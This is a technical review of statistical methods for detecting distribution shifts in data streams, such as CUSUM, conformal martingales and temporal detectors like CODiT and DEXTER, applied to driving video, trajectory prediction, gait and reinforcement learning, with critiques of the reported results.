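All detectors had the same mean time to false alarm, and each ran for 10,000 trials. On city traffic, CUSUM took 3 samples on average to detect the shift when it had the full distributions of normal and OOD errors. It took 5 when a single bell curve replaced the OOD distribution, and 8 when bell curves replaced both. A moving z-score took 15 samples and a chi-square test took 50. The z-score was a weak baseline because it compares each error with the average of recent errors, which soon after a shift are also OOD errors.

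In practice, the distribution of OOD errors is often unknown. Guo and colleagues then assume that a shift moves the distribution of normal errors up by at least $\kappa$, and use $\log\big(f(e_t - \kappa)/f(e_t)\big)$ as the evidence from an error $e_t$. Setting $\kappa$ too low delays detection somewhat, but setting it too high can disable the detector. In their test with a true shift of 2.5, $\kappa = 1$ worked while 5 and 10 failed. For a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the evidence after a shift $\eta$ averages $\kappa(\eta - \kappa/2)$ per input. That is 2 for $\kappa = 1$, zero for $\kappa = 5$ and −25 for $\kappa = 10$, so on average the shifted inputs add no evidence of a shift at $\kappa = 5$ and count as evidence against one at $\kappa = 10$.

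Monitoring prediction errors also adds a delay that the reported figures don't include. The error of a path prediction is known only after the predicted period, which is 6 to 25 frames in these datasets, whereas an embedding score is available immediately.

### Errors with two normal modes

*Dynamic Aware* (Guo and Su, 2025) found that prediction errors in normal traffic fall into a low-error mode and a high-error mode in three driving datasets, with the high-error mode accounting for 6% to 42% of the errors. Errors stay low on motorways except during manoeuvres such as lane changes, but often switch between the two modes at busy junctions. A single CUSUM can therefore raise a false alarm at a difficult but normal junction, and a threshold high enough to prevent this delays detection on an easy road.

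The mode-aware CUSUM keeps a separate total for each mode. For every new error, it identifies the more probable mode and compares the error with that mode's normal distribution. It then updates that mode's total and checks it against that mode's threshold.

Guo and Su simulated four patterns of switching. When modes tended to persist but switched at random, the detection delay fell from 18.7 steps to 11.2, and the time between false alarms rose from about 1,200 steps to 2,200. When the mode never changed, the delay fell only from 12.3 steps to 11.8. For independent switching at every step, they report a 14.6% reduction in delay, but the delays they give fall from 13.8 steps to 12.9, a reduction of 6.5%.

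The threshold formula also doesn't match its description. Guo and Su write that the threshold becomes more conservative when errors are volatile. In the formula, the threshold is proportional to $1/\hat\sigma^2$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the recent spread of errors in that mode, so doubling the spread cuts the threshold to a quarter. The allowance does grow with the spread, which may be what limits false alarms.

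Most of these results assume that the distribution of OOD errors is known. In a separate comparison, the delay rose from 8.2 steps to 12.4 when it was unknown. The OOD cases were again small alterations designed to mislead the model. The area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average share of alarms that are correct, was 0.11 and 0.20 for the two prediction models. This was about twice the ordinary CUSUM's result, but most alarms were still false. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) also argues that CUSUM's assumption of stationary or known noise does not hold in urban driving.

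### Bayesian online change-point detection

Unlike CUSUM, *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) directly computes the probability of a change. It assumes that the stream consists of segments, and that the data within each segment are independent draws from one distribution. After every input, the algorithm updates a probability for each possible run length, which is the number of inputs since the last change of any kind. The run length therefore also grows while the inputs are normal.

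Let $a_t(r)$ be the joint probability of a run length $r$ and all scores up to time $t$. Let $\pi_t(r)$ be the probability of the newest score as predicted from the previous $r$ scores, and let the hazard $H$ be the chance that a segment ends at any given step. Each run either continues or ends:

$$a_t(r+1) = a_{t-1}(r)\,\pi_t(r)\,(1-H), \qquad a_t(0) = \sum_r a_{t-1}(r)\,\pi_t(r)\,H$$

Dividing by the sum over all run lengths gives the probabilities.

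Suppose that scores have followed a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for a long time, and that $H = 1/1000$. If a change occurs, the new mean is drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. Then three scores of 3 arrive. Each is very improbable if the old segment is continuing. If a new segment has begun, the first score can be predicted only vaguely, but it gives an estimate of the new mean, from which the other two can be predicted well. The probability that a change came just before these scores is 1.8% after the first, 54% after the second and 99% after the third.

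With a constant hazard, the formulas above give $r = 0$ a probability of exactly $H$ after every input, whatever the scores, so an alarm based on that probability would never work. Evidence of a change appears in the probabilities of slightly longer run lengths, so the alarm should use the probability that a change occurred within, say, the last 20 inputs.

The algorithm also detects any other change, including the fog lifting, so a monitor must compare the current segment with normal data to decide whether it is OOD. Correlated scores are also a problem here, because the algorithm assumes that scores within a segment are independent. It gives the same 99% for three frames of one unusual van as for three independent scores. Adams and MacKay demonstrated the method on share returns, mining disasters and measurements from a well, but did not measure its detection delays or false alarms.

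### STREAM-OOD

A constant hazard makes a change equally likely at every moment. Khalili and colleagues replaced it with a small neural network that estimates the chance of a change from four numbers: the current score, its difference from the previous score, a moving average, and whether the monitor currently indicates a possible shift. They trained the network on recordings in which every change between normal and OOD conditions was labelled. The network does not take the images as input.

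The current score affects the result twice, through the hazard and through the usual prediction term. A strict Bayesian calculation would fix the hazard before the score is observed, so the output is better understood as a learned alarm signal than as a true probability. Khalili and colleagues acknowledge that learning the hazard cannot remove the trade-off between delay and false alarms.

Their data are unusually realistic: 1,440 hours of video from traffic cameras at 30 New York intersections, with 679 OOD events. The events include rain, snow, construction work and rare vehicles such as forklifts, along with covered lenses and tilted cameras that Khalili and colleagues simulated on the real video. They last from about three minutes to more than 12 hours. The table compares four detectors on the same kind of score:

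| Detector | Delay in frames | False alarms per hour | Alerts per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Constant hazard of 0.01 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Tuned constant hazard | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Learned hazard | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The detector with the learned hazard did best on every measure, but it was also the only one trained on labelled changes, so part of its advantage may come from the labels. The hazard of 0.01 was a weak baseline because it implies a change every 100 frames on average, while the recordings contain about one an hour.

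When Khalili and colleagues trained the network on 20 intersections and tested it on the other 10, the delay rose only from 3.0 to 3.2 frames and false alarms from 1.6 to 1.7 per hour. This is good evidence that the network had not just memorised particular places. But all the cameras are in one city and supplied an average of 48 hours of video each.

The supplement defines the delay in frames but gives no frame rate, so it is unclear how long three frames are. At 25 frames per second they would last about an eighth of a second, but nobody could label the onset of rain, for example, that precisely. The definition also counts a missed event as a delay equal to its whole duration. At the same frame rate, missing a single three-minute event would add 6.6 frames to the average, so the detector would have to catch all 679 events. A much lower frame rate seems more likely.

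The false-alarm rate is easier to interpret. At 1.6 false alarms per hour, the 739 hours of normal video would produce about 1,180, compared with 679 real events. However, an alert counts as false only if it overlaps no event, so a monitor that alerted continuously would score perfectly on delay, false alarms and fragmentation. Reporting the share of normal time spent under an alert would close this loophole.

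Khalili and colleagues say they cannot currently release the private data, so other researchers cannot check the results. To train the hazard on local video, an operator also needs records of when past shifts began and ended.

### When to update the reference

Normal conditions at an intersection change with the seasons, so a fixed reference gradually goes out of date. But if the monitor keeps updating the reference, it may learn to treat a shift as normal. Suppose the reference average moves 0.1% of the way towards each new score. If haze raises the scores by one standard deviation over 10,000 frames, or just under seven minutes, the reference trails them by only 0.1 standard deviations. CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 would probably miss the haze, which would be obvious against a fixed reference.

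STREAM-OOD uses conformal p-values to decide when to update its reference, and pauses updates when they indicate a possible shift. This protects the reference from sudden changes, such as a tilted camera. A slow shift can still get through if each input looks ordinary compared with the recently updated reference. The monitor may also fail to adapt to a permanent change. After the city builds a new bus lane, for example, the alert may stay on until someone accepts the new scene as normal. Keeping the original reference and periodically comparing the updated one with it would expose slow drift.

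### Conformal test martingales

CUSUM needs a threshold that suits the distribution of scores. A conformal test martingale avoids this by accumulating conformal p-values, which are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for exchangeable data, whatever the score. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains the method as a gambler betting against exchangeability. The gambler starts with one unit of money, and each p-value multiplies it by a factor that averages 1 if the data are exchangeable. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off on exchangeable data, however long the stream.

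*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) multiplies together the factors $\epsilon p^{\epsilon-1}$ for successive p-values $p$, then averages the products over all $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ alone, the factor is $0.5/\sqrt{p}$. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 1 halves it. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the product from 1 to 125, which triggers the alarm.

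The inequality holds for any fair bet. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), conformal prediction's contribution is to let the test reuse the same data at every step without a penalty for repeated testing. *WATCH* (2025) extends the approach to weighted p-values for monitoring deployed AI systems.

The basic method is slow to detect **late shifts**. The bets are fair, but the gambler's fortune usually shrinks on normal inputs, because rare large wins keep the average at 1. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the logarithm of the fortune falls by 0.19 per normal input. After a shift of one standard deviation it rises by about 0.42 per input, so a shift at the very start takes about 11 inputs to detect. If the shift comes after an hour of normal video at 25 frames per second, the gambler must first win back that hour's losses, and detection takes about 41,000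 inputs, or 27 minutes.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that the delay of standard methods can grow in proportion to the time before the change. They instead start a new bet at every input and divide the initial money among the starting times. The bet that starts just after the change has lost nothing, but it must grow to make up for its small share of the money, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. In the example, the hour of normal video would add a few dozen inputs to the delay instead of 41,000. In their simulation, restarting detected the change up to about 350 times faster. That comparison used an aggressive bet ($\epsilon = 0.15$) that typically loses about two-thirds of its money on each normal input, so a gentler bet would have narrowed the gap.

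Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, also restart the bets, and prove that no method can avoid the logarithmic penalty if it limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. They also address contamination, which occurs because the standard method ranks each score among all earlier ones. OOD scores gradually join the comparison, and later OOD inputs start to look normal. Following earlier work by Shaer and colleagues, they compare each score with a fixed reference set instead. On simulated data and corrupted photographs, their detector responded two to five times faster than earlier martingales when the shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal inputs.

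A fixed reference set introduces error because a finite sample only approximates the distribution of scores on normal inputs. Liu and colleagues apply a deduction to every bet to account for this error. With the simplest version of the deduction and 95% confidence in the reference, a bet on higher scores can grow only if the AUROC exceeds 0.64 for 100 reference scores, or 0.54 for 1,000. A weak score therefore needs a large reference set, even if the shift lasts a long time.

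### Martingales on dependent streams

Both of these newer methods assume independent scores. Dependence between neighbours breaks exchangeability, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) explains, and a martingale can then grow on normal data. If a parked van gives every frame a p-value of 0.1, the first such value is chance, but after a few frames the next one is predictable, so the bet is no longer fair. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, each frame multiplies the martingale by 1.58, and it passes 100 after 11 frames. Any steady scene with a p-value below 0.25 will eventually push it past 100 too.

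Cai and Koutsoukos recognised this problem in 2020, warning that on time-correlated inputs the martingale "will increase continuously even for in-distribution examples". They therefore compute it over only the latest 5, 10 or 20 frames, arguing that frames in such a short window differ mainly by random noise and can count as exchangeable. But frames that are exchangeable with one another may still differ as a group from the calibration frames. Ten frames of the van are an example, and they would multiply the martingale by 98. A short window limits how far the martingale can grow, but it does not restore the 1% guarantee.

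Another version examines one frame at a time. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, produces several reconstructions of the frame, and each gives a p-value. CUSUM then accumulates the logarithm of the martingale computed from these p-values over time. In one normal drive, the value rose because the autoencoder could not reproduce a speed-limit sign.

The test used 200 simulated episodes of emergency braking at 20 frames per second, 92 of which included rain heavier than in the training data. Both versions detected all 92. Depending on the settings, the average delay was 12 to 21 frames, or about a second at most, and at most two of the 108 normal episodes had false alarms. Cai and Koutsoukos chose the settings by searching for a short delay, apparently on the same episodes. The episode they describe in detail lasts seven seconds, so 108 like it would total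 less than 13 minutes of normal driving. A detector that averaged 14 false alarms an hour would have a 5% chance of raising none in that time.

Dependence is less of an obstacle when the aim is to locate a change after the fact. *Conformal changepoint localization* (2026) includes a version for dependent data and tests it on simulated sequences of 500 values that change after the 200th. Its confidence sets stayed close to the true change, even when the dependence faded gradually instead of ending at a fixed distance. The method compares the data on both sides of each candidate point, so it suits reviewing a recorded incident better than raising a live alarm.

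## Detecting shifts that show only in the order of inputs

If a moving car's camera freezes on an ordinary street scene, every frame resembles the training data, so its per-sample score is normal. A window test might still reject, because fifty identical scores look like a shift if their common value is fairly high or low, but it would reject just as often at a red light. In a skid, the scene keeps changing, and any one frame could come from a car that is turning normally. Only the way the frames follow one another is unusual, so a monitor needs them in their original order to detect the skid.

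### Lag-1 correlation in a sliding window

Suppose a stream of scores has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a lag-1 correlation of 0.9. A software fault then scrambles the order of the inputs, so that consecutive scores become independent while each value occurs as often as before. A threshold on single scores flags the same share of inputs before and after the fault. A window test at the nominal 5% level does worse, because its alarms become rarer after the fault. It rejects 49% of the normal windows, because their scores are correlated, but only 5% of the scrambled ones.

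The lag-1 coefficient $r_1$, computed from the same 50 scores, does separate the two conditions. Short windows bias it somewhat downward, so it averages about 0.8 in normal windows, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.1, and about −0.02 in scrambled windows, with a standard deviation of 0.14. An alarm triggered below 0.4 would misclassify fewer than 1% of windows of either kind and would sound after about 25 scrambled inputs. The threshold should still be set using whole normal recordings, because the correlation also varies under normal conditions, for example between a motorway and a junction.

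If the camera freezes, all fifty scores are equal and $r_1$ is undefined, because it becomes zero divided by zero. This failure is easy to catch with a separate check for identical images, since sensor noise makes a working camera very unlikely to send the same image twice. Reversing the sequence does not change $r_1$, because the sum contains the same pairs of neighbours. The coefficient also depends only on the scores, so a jump between two different scenes goes undetected if their scores are similar.

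### Optical flow

For video, a detector can measure movement directly with optical flow, which estimates how far and in which direction each part of the picture moves between two frames. Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, compute six flow fields from seven consecutive frames and split them into horizontal and vertical movement. One encoder per direction compresses the flow into 12 variables, and a decoder reconstructs the flow from them. During training, a penalty pulls the distribution of these variables towards a fixed bell curve, the prior. The score uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far a new sequence's variables depart from the prior.

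Feng and colleagues trained the network on simulated drives along straight roads. They tested it on rain and on 60 episodes with unfamiliar movement, such as a pedestrian appearing in the lane, a crash ahead or emergency braking. The AUROC was between 0.980 and 0.992, compared with at most 0.81 for two detectors that score frames one at a time. But at the threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar movement, only 48% of the alarms were correct. Using a different distance and fitting the prior to the training data raised this to 83%. On real street scenes with added rain, one of the single-frame detectors had a higher AUROC (0.87 compared with 0.83).

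Flow leaves out most of what a scene looks like, which helps in unfamiliar places. The average AUROC fell only from 0.986 to 0.980 when the training and test videos came from different collections. But flow is poorly suited to detecting a frozen camera. A frozen image has no flow, and the training drives included waits at junctions, when much of the view has none either.

### Learning the normal order with CODiT

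CODiT, the method of Kaur and colleagues, also works on data other than video. To detect OOD windows that would pass for normal once shuffled, which they call temporal OOD windows, they train a network to recognise changes to the normal order:

1. Take a window of 16 frames from a normal drive and apply one of five transformations at random: drop every second frame, shuffle the frames, reverse them, reverse only the second half, or leave them alone.
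2. Train the network to name the transformation. It gives a probability for each of the five.
3. Apply a random transformation to each new window. The score is the network's prediction error, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the correct answer.
4. Turn the score into a conformal p-value by ranking it among the scores of calibration windows.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with more random transformations, 20 in the driving tests, and combine the p-values.

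If the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.11. A frozen camera produces sixteen copies of one frame, which look the same after any shuffle or reversal, so the network has no basis for choosing an answer. If it gives each answer a probability of 0.2, the score is 1.61. Normal windows recorded at a red light are almost as ambiguous, so a frozen camera stands out less if the calibration set contains many of them.

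Repeating the draw helps because an OOD window may look normal under one transformation but is less likely to do so under several. Each draw takes the network about 3 milliseconds, so twenty draws take about 60 milliseconds unless the hardware runs them in parallel. That is longer than the 40 milliseconds between frames at 25 frames per second.

To combine $n$ p-values, CODiT uses Fisher's method:

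$$p_{\text{combined}} = t\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{(-\ln t)^i}{i!}, \qquad t = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$$

Five p-values of 0.1, none of them remarkable alone, combine to 0.011.

### Whether p-values from one window are independent

Fisher's method needs independent p-values, but these all come from the same input window. Kaur and colleagues treat them as independent because each uses a newly drawn transformation and a newly drawn calibration set. But if a normal window is hard to read, for example because traffic is moving slowly, its scores will tend to be high under most transformations, so its p-values will tend to be low together. Kaur and colleagues don't account for this, so their proof does not establish the guarantee.

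The possible error grows with the number of draws. If all the p-values were equal, the nominal 5% false-alarm rate would really be 16% with five draws, 25% with 20 and 31% with 100.

The measured dependence seems much weaker than this worst case. With 14 calibration windows and five draws, the false-alarm rate on normal drives stayed below the stated level at every setting from 5% to 50%. This is partly because the calibration set was so small that no p-value could fall below $1/15$. But all the published checks used five draws, while the main driving tests used 20 and the gait tests used 100.

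*Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees*, the 2024 journal version, still has this problem. Its merging rules can allow for dependence between windows, but it uses Fisher's formula within each window, so the values it merges may already be too small. Also using twice the arithmetic mean within each window would be safe but less sensitive.

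### Results on weather, frozen cameras, skids and gait

Kaur and colleagues first tested CODiT on simulated drives with added weather or darkness. The table gives the AUROC for three of these conditions:

| Condition | CODiT | Optical flow | Better of two single-frame detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.997 | 0.861 | 0.520 |
| Snow | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.975 |
| Night | 0.989 | 0.751 | 0.956 |

By their own definition, these shifts are visible in single frames, so the results are little evidence that the detectors can find shifts that show only in order. The fog result may also be partly an artefact of the software that added the weather, which was made for altering individual road images. If it draws new fog on each frame, the fog flickers, and a temporal detector can pick up the flicker. That would explain why CODiT flagged the first foggy window of every drive, even though the fog thickened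 gradually. It would also explain why the optical-flow detector responded to fog, since smoothly animated fog hardly changed the flow in two examples that Feng and colleagues examined.

The frozen-camera test isolates order better. Kaur and colleagues took 27 normal drives, chose a random frame in each, and repeated it until the end of the drive. The single-frame detectors performed poorly, and CODiT did better than optical flow.

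CODiT also beat optical flow on 100 real clips of skidding cars. Its AUROC was 0.908 with five draws, and using only three transformations lowered it to between 0.848 and 0.877. But the skid test did not include a single-frame detector, so differences in scenery between the skids and the normal clips may account for part of the result.

For gait, they used walking records from 16 healthy people and 27 patients with Parkinson's disease, Huntington's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). The transformations were frequency filters instead of reorderings. The baseline was a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data, trained on autocorrelation features. These are the AUROCs for windows of 16:

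| Patients | Autocorrelation baseline | CODiT |
|---|---|---|
| ALS | 0.783 | 0.686 |
| Parkinson's | 0.741 | 0.854 |
| Huntington's | 0.770 | 0.942 |
| All | 0.762 | 0.839 |

CODiT did better overall, but the simple baseline did clearly better on ALS. With windows of 18 or 20, CODiT led on ALS by two or three points, but differences of that size mean little with only five healthy people in the test set. The comparison also lacks a detector that scores single strides. If patients take slower strides, some of the AUROC comes from individual values and not from their order.

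### Pairs of consecutive prediction errors

*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* describes DC-MMD, a detector that Guo and Su developed after their mode-aware CUSUM. DC-MMD uses a hidden Markov model to represent a path predictor's normal switching between low-error and high-error modes. The monitor cannot observe the mode directly. At each step, the mode switches with a fixed probability, and the error is drawn at random from the current mode's distribution. In the fitted models, the switching probability was about 0.15 for cars following one another on a highway and 0.91 in areas crowded with pedestrians.

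A change in the switching probability can be a pure transition shift. If the probability is 0.15 in both directions, each mode occurs half of the time, and 42.5% of consecutive pairs of errors are both from the low mode. If it rises to 0.85 in both directions, each mode still occurs half of the time, so single errors have the same distribution as before, but only 7.5% of consecutive pairs are both from the low mode.

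DC-MMD therefore works with pairs:

1. Estimate the normal distribution of pairs $(e_{t-1}, e_t)$ from the predictor's training data.
2. Divide the live errors into blocks of $m = 50$, which gives 49 pairs per block.
3. Compute the distance $D_k$ between the pairs in block $k$ and the normal pairs.
4. Update a running total, $W_k = \max(0,\; W_{k-1} + D_k - \zeta)$, and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold $b$.

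The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a kernel $\kappa$, a similarity that equals 1 for identical pairs and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

$$D^2 = E[\kappa(X,X')] + E[\kappa(Y,Y')] - 2E[\kappa(X,Y)]$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are random pairs from the block, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are random normal pairs. $D$ is zero if the two distributions are the same.

Guo and Su give an upper bound on the average delay in the worst case:

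$$\text{delay} \le m\left(\frac{b}{g^2} + \frac{\sqrt{d}}{g}\right), \qquad g = \sqrt{d} - \sqrt{a}$$

In this formula, $d$ is the true distance between OOD and normal pairs, minus $\zeta$. The term $a$ reflects the noise in a single block and shrinks as blocks get longer. The delay grows in proportion to the threshold $b$, while the mean time to false alarm grows at least exponentially in $b$.

The bound makes sense only if $d$ is larger than $a$. With blocks of 50, $a$ is at least 0.2 for any data, and $\zeta$ is 0.05, so the bound covers only distances above 0.25. If the two modes are narrow and far apart, changing the switching probability from 0.15 to 0.85 gives a distance of 0.7, but changing it from 0.15 to 0.32 gives only 0.17. DC-MMD might still detect the smaller change, but the theorem would not limit the detection delay.

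The choice of $\zeta$ also weakens the false-alarm guarantee. Guo and Su set it to the average distance of normal blocks, so each normal block adds zero to the total on average. The total therefore has no tendency to fall, contrary to what they write, and it eventually passes any threshold, much sooner than the exponential bound suggests. A somewhat larger $\zeta$ would fix this.

On recorded traffic, DC-MMD outperformed every other method tested, with an AUROC of 0.93 on highways, 0.89 in mixed city traffic and 0.84 in dense, unstructured traffic. The next best, mode-aware CUSUM, reached 0.88, 0.82 and 0.77. But the OOD cases were slightly altered vehicle paths that raised the average error by 148%, so they were far from pure transition shifts. Simulated errors that drifted slowly but looked normal individually give better evidence for using pairs, and DC-MMD had the shortest delay on those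 as well.

The published delays of about 17 steps are hard to reconcile with the algorithm, which checks only after every fiftieth error, so the next check should come 25 steps after a shift on average. A footnote mentions sliding windows, so the experiments may have used overlapping blocks.

Like CUSUM on prediction errors, DC-MMD can't be applied until the true paths of the other vehicles are known. Because it monitors errors rather than embeddings, it can't be used on models whose errors never become known. The algorithm would run equally well on pairs of consecutive per-sample scores, which are available immediately. The scrambled stream described above would produce clearly different pairs, but Guo and Su did not test this variant.

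### Correlated noise in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot, by rewarding it for good outcomes. At each step the agent observes a state, for example the positions and speeds of its joints, and chooses an action. Physics links each state to the next, so states normally follow one another in a regular order.

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that real faults are often correlated over time. For example, dirt on a robot's camera lens distorts a series of images in a similar way. In their tests, the data contain random noise from the start of each run. At a random moment the noise becomes correlated, so that each value is, say, 0.95 times the previous one plus fresh noise. The noise's overall strength is meant to stay the same.

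The DEXTER detector takes a window of the latest 10 observations and treats each coordinate as a separate time series. It computes 794 statistics per series, including autocorrelations, the number of peaks and the frequency spectrum. An isolation forest then repeatedly splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate the new window from the others. Unusual windows need fewer splits. The final score is the average over all coordinates.

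When the observations were pure noise, DEXTER had an AUROC of 0.89. PEDM, which predicts the next state from the current state and action and scores the prediction error, had 0.51. The best prediction of uncorrelated noise is its mean, and correlated noise of the same strength is just as far from the mean on average, so PEDM's errors do not grow. PEDM's near-chance score also suggests that the strength of the noise stayed constant. The printed formula leaves some doubt, because with a coefficient of 0.95 the noise becomes 3.2 times as strong unless the fresh noise added at each step is weaker.

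In simulated control tasks, DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 17 of 18 settings with noise in the observations and in 11 of 12 with noise in the state itself. Some of these AUROCs were still modest, falling below 0.7 for a simulated robot arm. PEDM did better than DEXTER on severe conventional faults, such as a strong outside force. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, PEDM's AUROC for these faults was between 0.90 and 1.00, while DEXTER's was between 0.55 and 0.71. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

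They also added a CUSUM to DEXTER, with a threshold meant to give false alarms in 1% of runs. As printed, the calibration leaves out the reset to zero that the live detector uses, so the threshold is too low. A random-walk approximation gives an actual false-alarm rate of about 2%.

### Why two features are enough

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replaced the 794 statistics with two, the average of the window and a similarity that falls as the latest value gets farther, in squared distance, from the nine before it. DEEDEE had a higher AUROC than DEXTER in 16 of 24 settings with correlated noise, and training took 2 seconds instead of 20 minutes. Aljaafari and colleagues write that neither feature is related to time, and leave open why the detector responds to correlated noise.

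A short calculation for pure noise suggests an answer. If the noise has variance 1 and $\rho_k$ is the correlation between values $k$ steps apart, the squared distances in the second feature have the expected sum

$$E[d] = 2\sum_{k=1}^{9}(1-\rho_k).$$

This value is 18 for independent noise and 3.9 for noise with a lag-1 correlation of 0.95, so the second feature in effect measures serial correlation.

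Reordering the values within a window does not change their average, but correlated values cancel out less, so window averages scatter 2.9 times as widely and more of them look unusual. Used alone, the average gave AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.87. The same scatter causes false alarms when a normal stream is correlated. The average can detect only an increase in correlation, because less correlated noise would make the averages look more ordinary.

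### Running transitions backwards

A sequence and its reverse have the same lag-1 correlation, so the direction of time might hold extra information. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a detector called ACTI. They trained one network to predict the next state $s_{t+1}$ from the current state $s_t$ and action $a_t$, and another to recover the current state from the next one. ACTI compares the probability densities that the two networks give to an observed transition:

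$$i_t = \log q_{\text{forward}}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) - \log q_{\text{reverse}}(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t)$$

It then measures how many standard deviations $i_t$ lies from its normal average at that point in a run, and averages the result over the latest 20 steps.

ACTI had the highest average AUROC of 15 detectors on six tasks, at 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM, 0.905 for DEXTER and 0.827 for the Mahalanobis score. But a control that used only the forward network, with the same calibration and averaging, matched ACTI's AUROC within the margin of error and raised its alarms about two steps sooner. The comparison with reversed time added no measurable benefit, and Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler control.

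Most of the measured improvement came from pooling. At medium severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of using one raised the AUROC by 0.040. Giving the networks the agent's action added only 0.010 across all severities. Three of the four faults in this main comparison also changed individual observations, through noise, missing values or a shift in level and spread, so the ranking is weak evidence about pure transition shifts.

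### What "correlation" means in the benchmark

The faults in this study come from *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a collection of tests for reinforcement-learning agents. One of these faults, "correlation break", takes some of the state's coordinates and shuffles each one's values separately over time. Every coordinate keeps its usual range, but a robot's left knee may now have its position from step 700 while the right knee has its position from step 410. The robot may never reach that combination, so a single observation can reveal the fault, even though it sounds like a pure transition shift.

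A per-sample distance can therefore beat a temporal method, as these AUROCs from Mittag and colleagues show:

| Task | Coordinates | Mahalanobis | DEXTER | ACTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 8 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Two-legged runner | 17 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged walker | 27 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Humanoid | 45 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Breakout (a video game) | 128 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

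The Mahalanobis score uses the covariance between coordinates, so it responds to impossible combinations of values. If two coordinates each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.95, the squared distance is about 4 for the pair (2, 2) but 160 for (2, −2), although 2 and −2 are equally common in each coordinate. DEXTER analyses each coordinate separately, so it can respond only to the loss of order. It does better on the lunar lander, which has few coordinates and therefore few impossible combinations for the Mahalanobis score to detect.

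Kaur and colleagues' definition of temporal OOD data offers a way to tell the two meanings apart. Shuffling whole observations within each window removes their order but keeps the coordinates of each moment together. If a detector still separates normal from OOD windows after the shuffle, it does not depend on order.

Observation delay, which replaces each observation with the one from up to ten steps earlier, comes closer to a pure transition shift. The observations are genuine and, apart from a jump at the start, follow one another normally, but they no longer match the agent's actions. On the lunar lander, the Mahalanobis score and DEXTER performed at about chance, with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.51. PEDM, which uses the actions, did best with 0.73. On Breakout, DEXTER with its added CUSUM did best with 0.72, and PEDM reached only 0.54.

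## Testing a detector on realistic streams before relying on it

On driving data, a detector may catch skids but miss fog, or catch fog but raise a false alarm at every red light. A test therefore needs several kinds of stream, with a result predicted for each, so that an unexpected result shows which assumption failed.

### Five test streams

1. **Long normal recordings**, in their original order, covering the conditions the monitor will meet.
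2. **OOD runs of several lengths.** For a window of 50, runs of 10, 25, 50, 200 and 1,000 inputs would be a reasonable choice. Each should be a consecutive stretch of a real OOD recording, not random draws like those in TRUST-LAPSE's simulated streams.
3. **Isolated OOD inputs**, for example one in every hundred.
4. **Normal inputs in an abnormal order**, such as frozen, reversed or scrambled video.
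5. **Slow drift**, such as dirt that builds up on a lens over several hours.

| Stream | Threshold on single inputs | Window test or CUSUM | Detector of transition shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal recordings | Few alarms, in clusters | Few alarms, if calibrated on whole recordings | Few alarms, if calibrated on whole recordings |
| OOD runs | Catches the same share of inputs at any run length | Catches runs that are long or strong enough | Catches them only if their order is also unusual |
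| Isolated OOD inputs | Catches the same share | Misses nearly all | May respond to the jumps |
| Abnormal order | No response | No reliable response | Catches it |
| Slow drift | Flags gradually more inputs | Catches it with a fixed reference | Usually misses it |

A detector that rarely raises alarms on synthetic data can still fail on normal recordings. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a conformal martingale that monitors the errors of a forecasting system. On independent synthetic scores, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On five uncorrupted public streams, including weather and road traffic, it raised at least one alarm in all 135 runs.

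Part of the reason is that each forecast covers 96 steps, so consecutive errors share 95 of their 96 target values. In a simulation of the textbook martingale, this overlap alone raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 to 58 or 59 out of 60. The real streams may also contain genuine changes, so some of the alarms in the 135 runs may have been correct.

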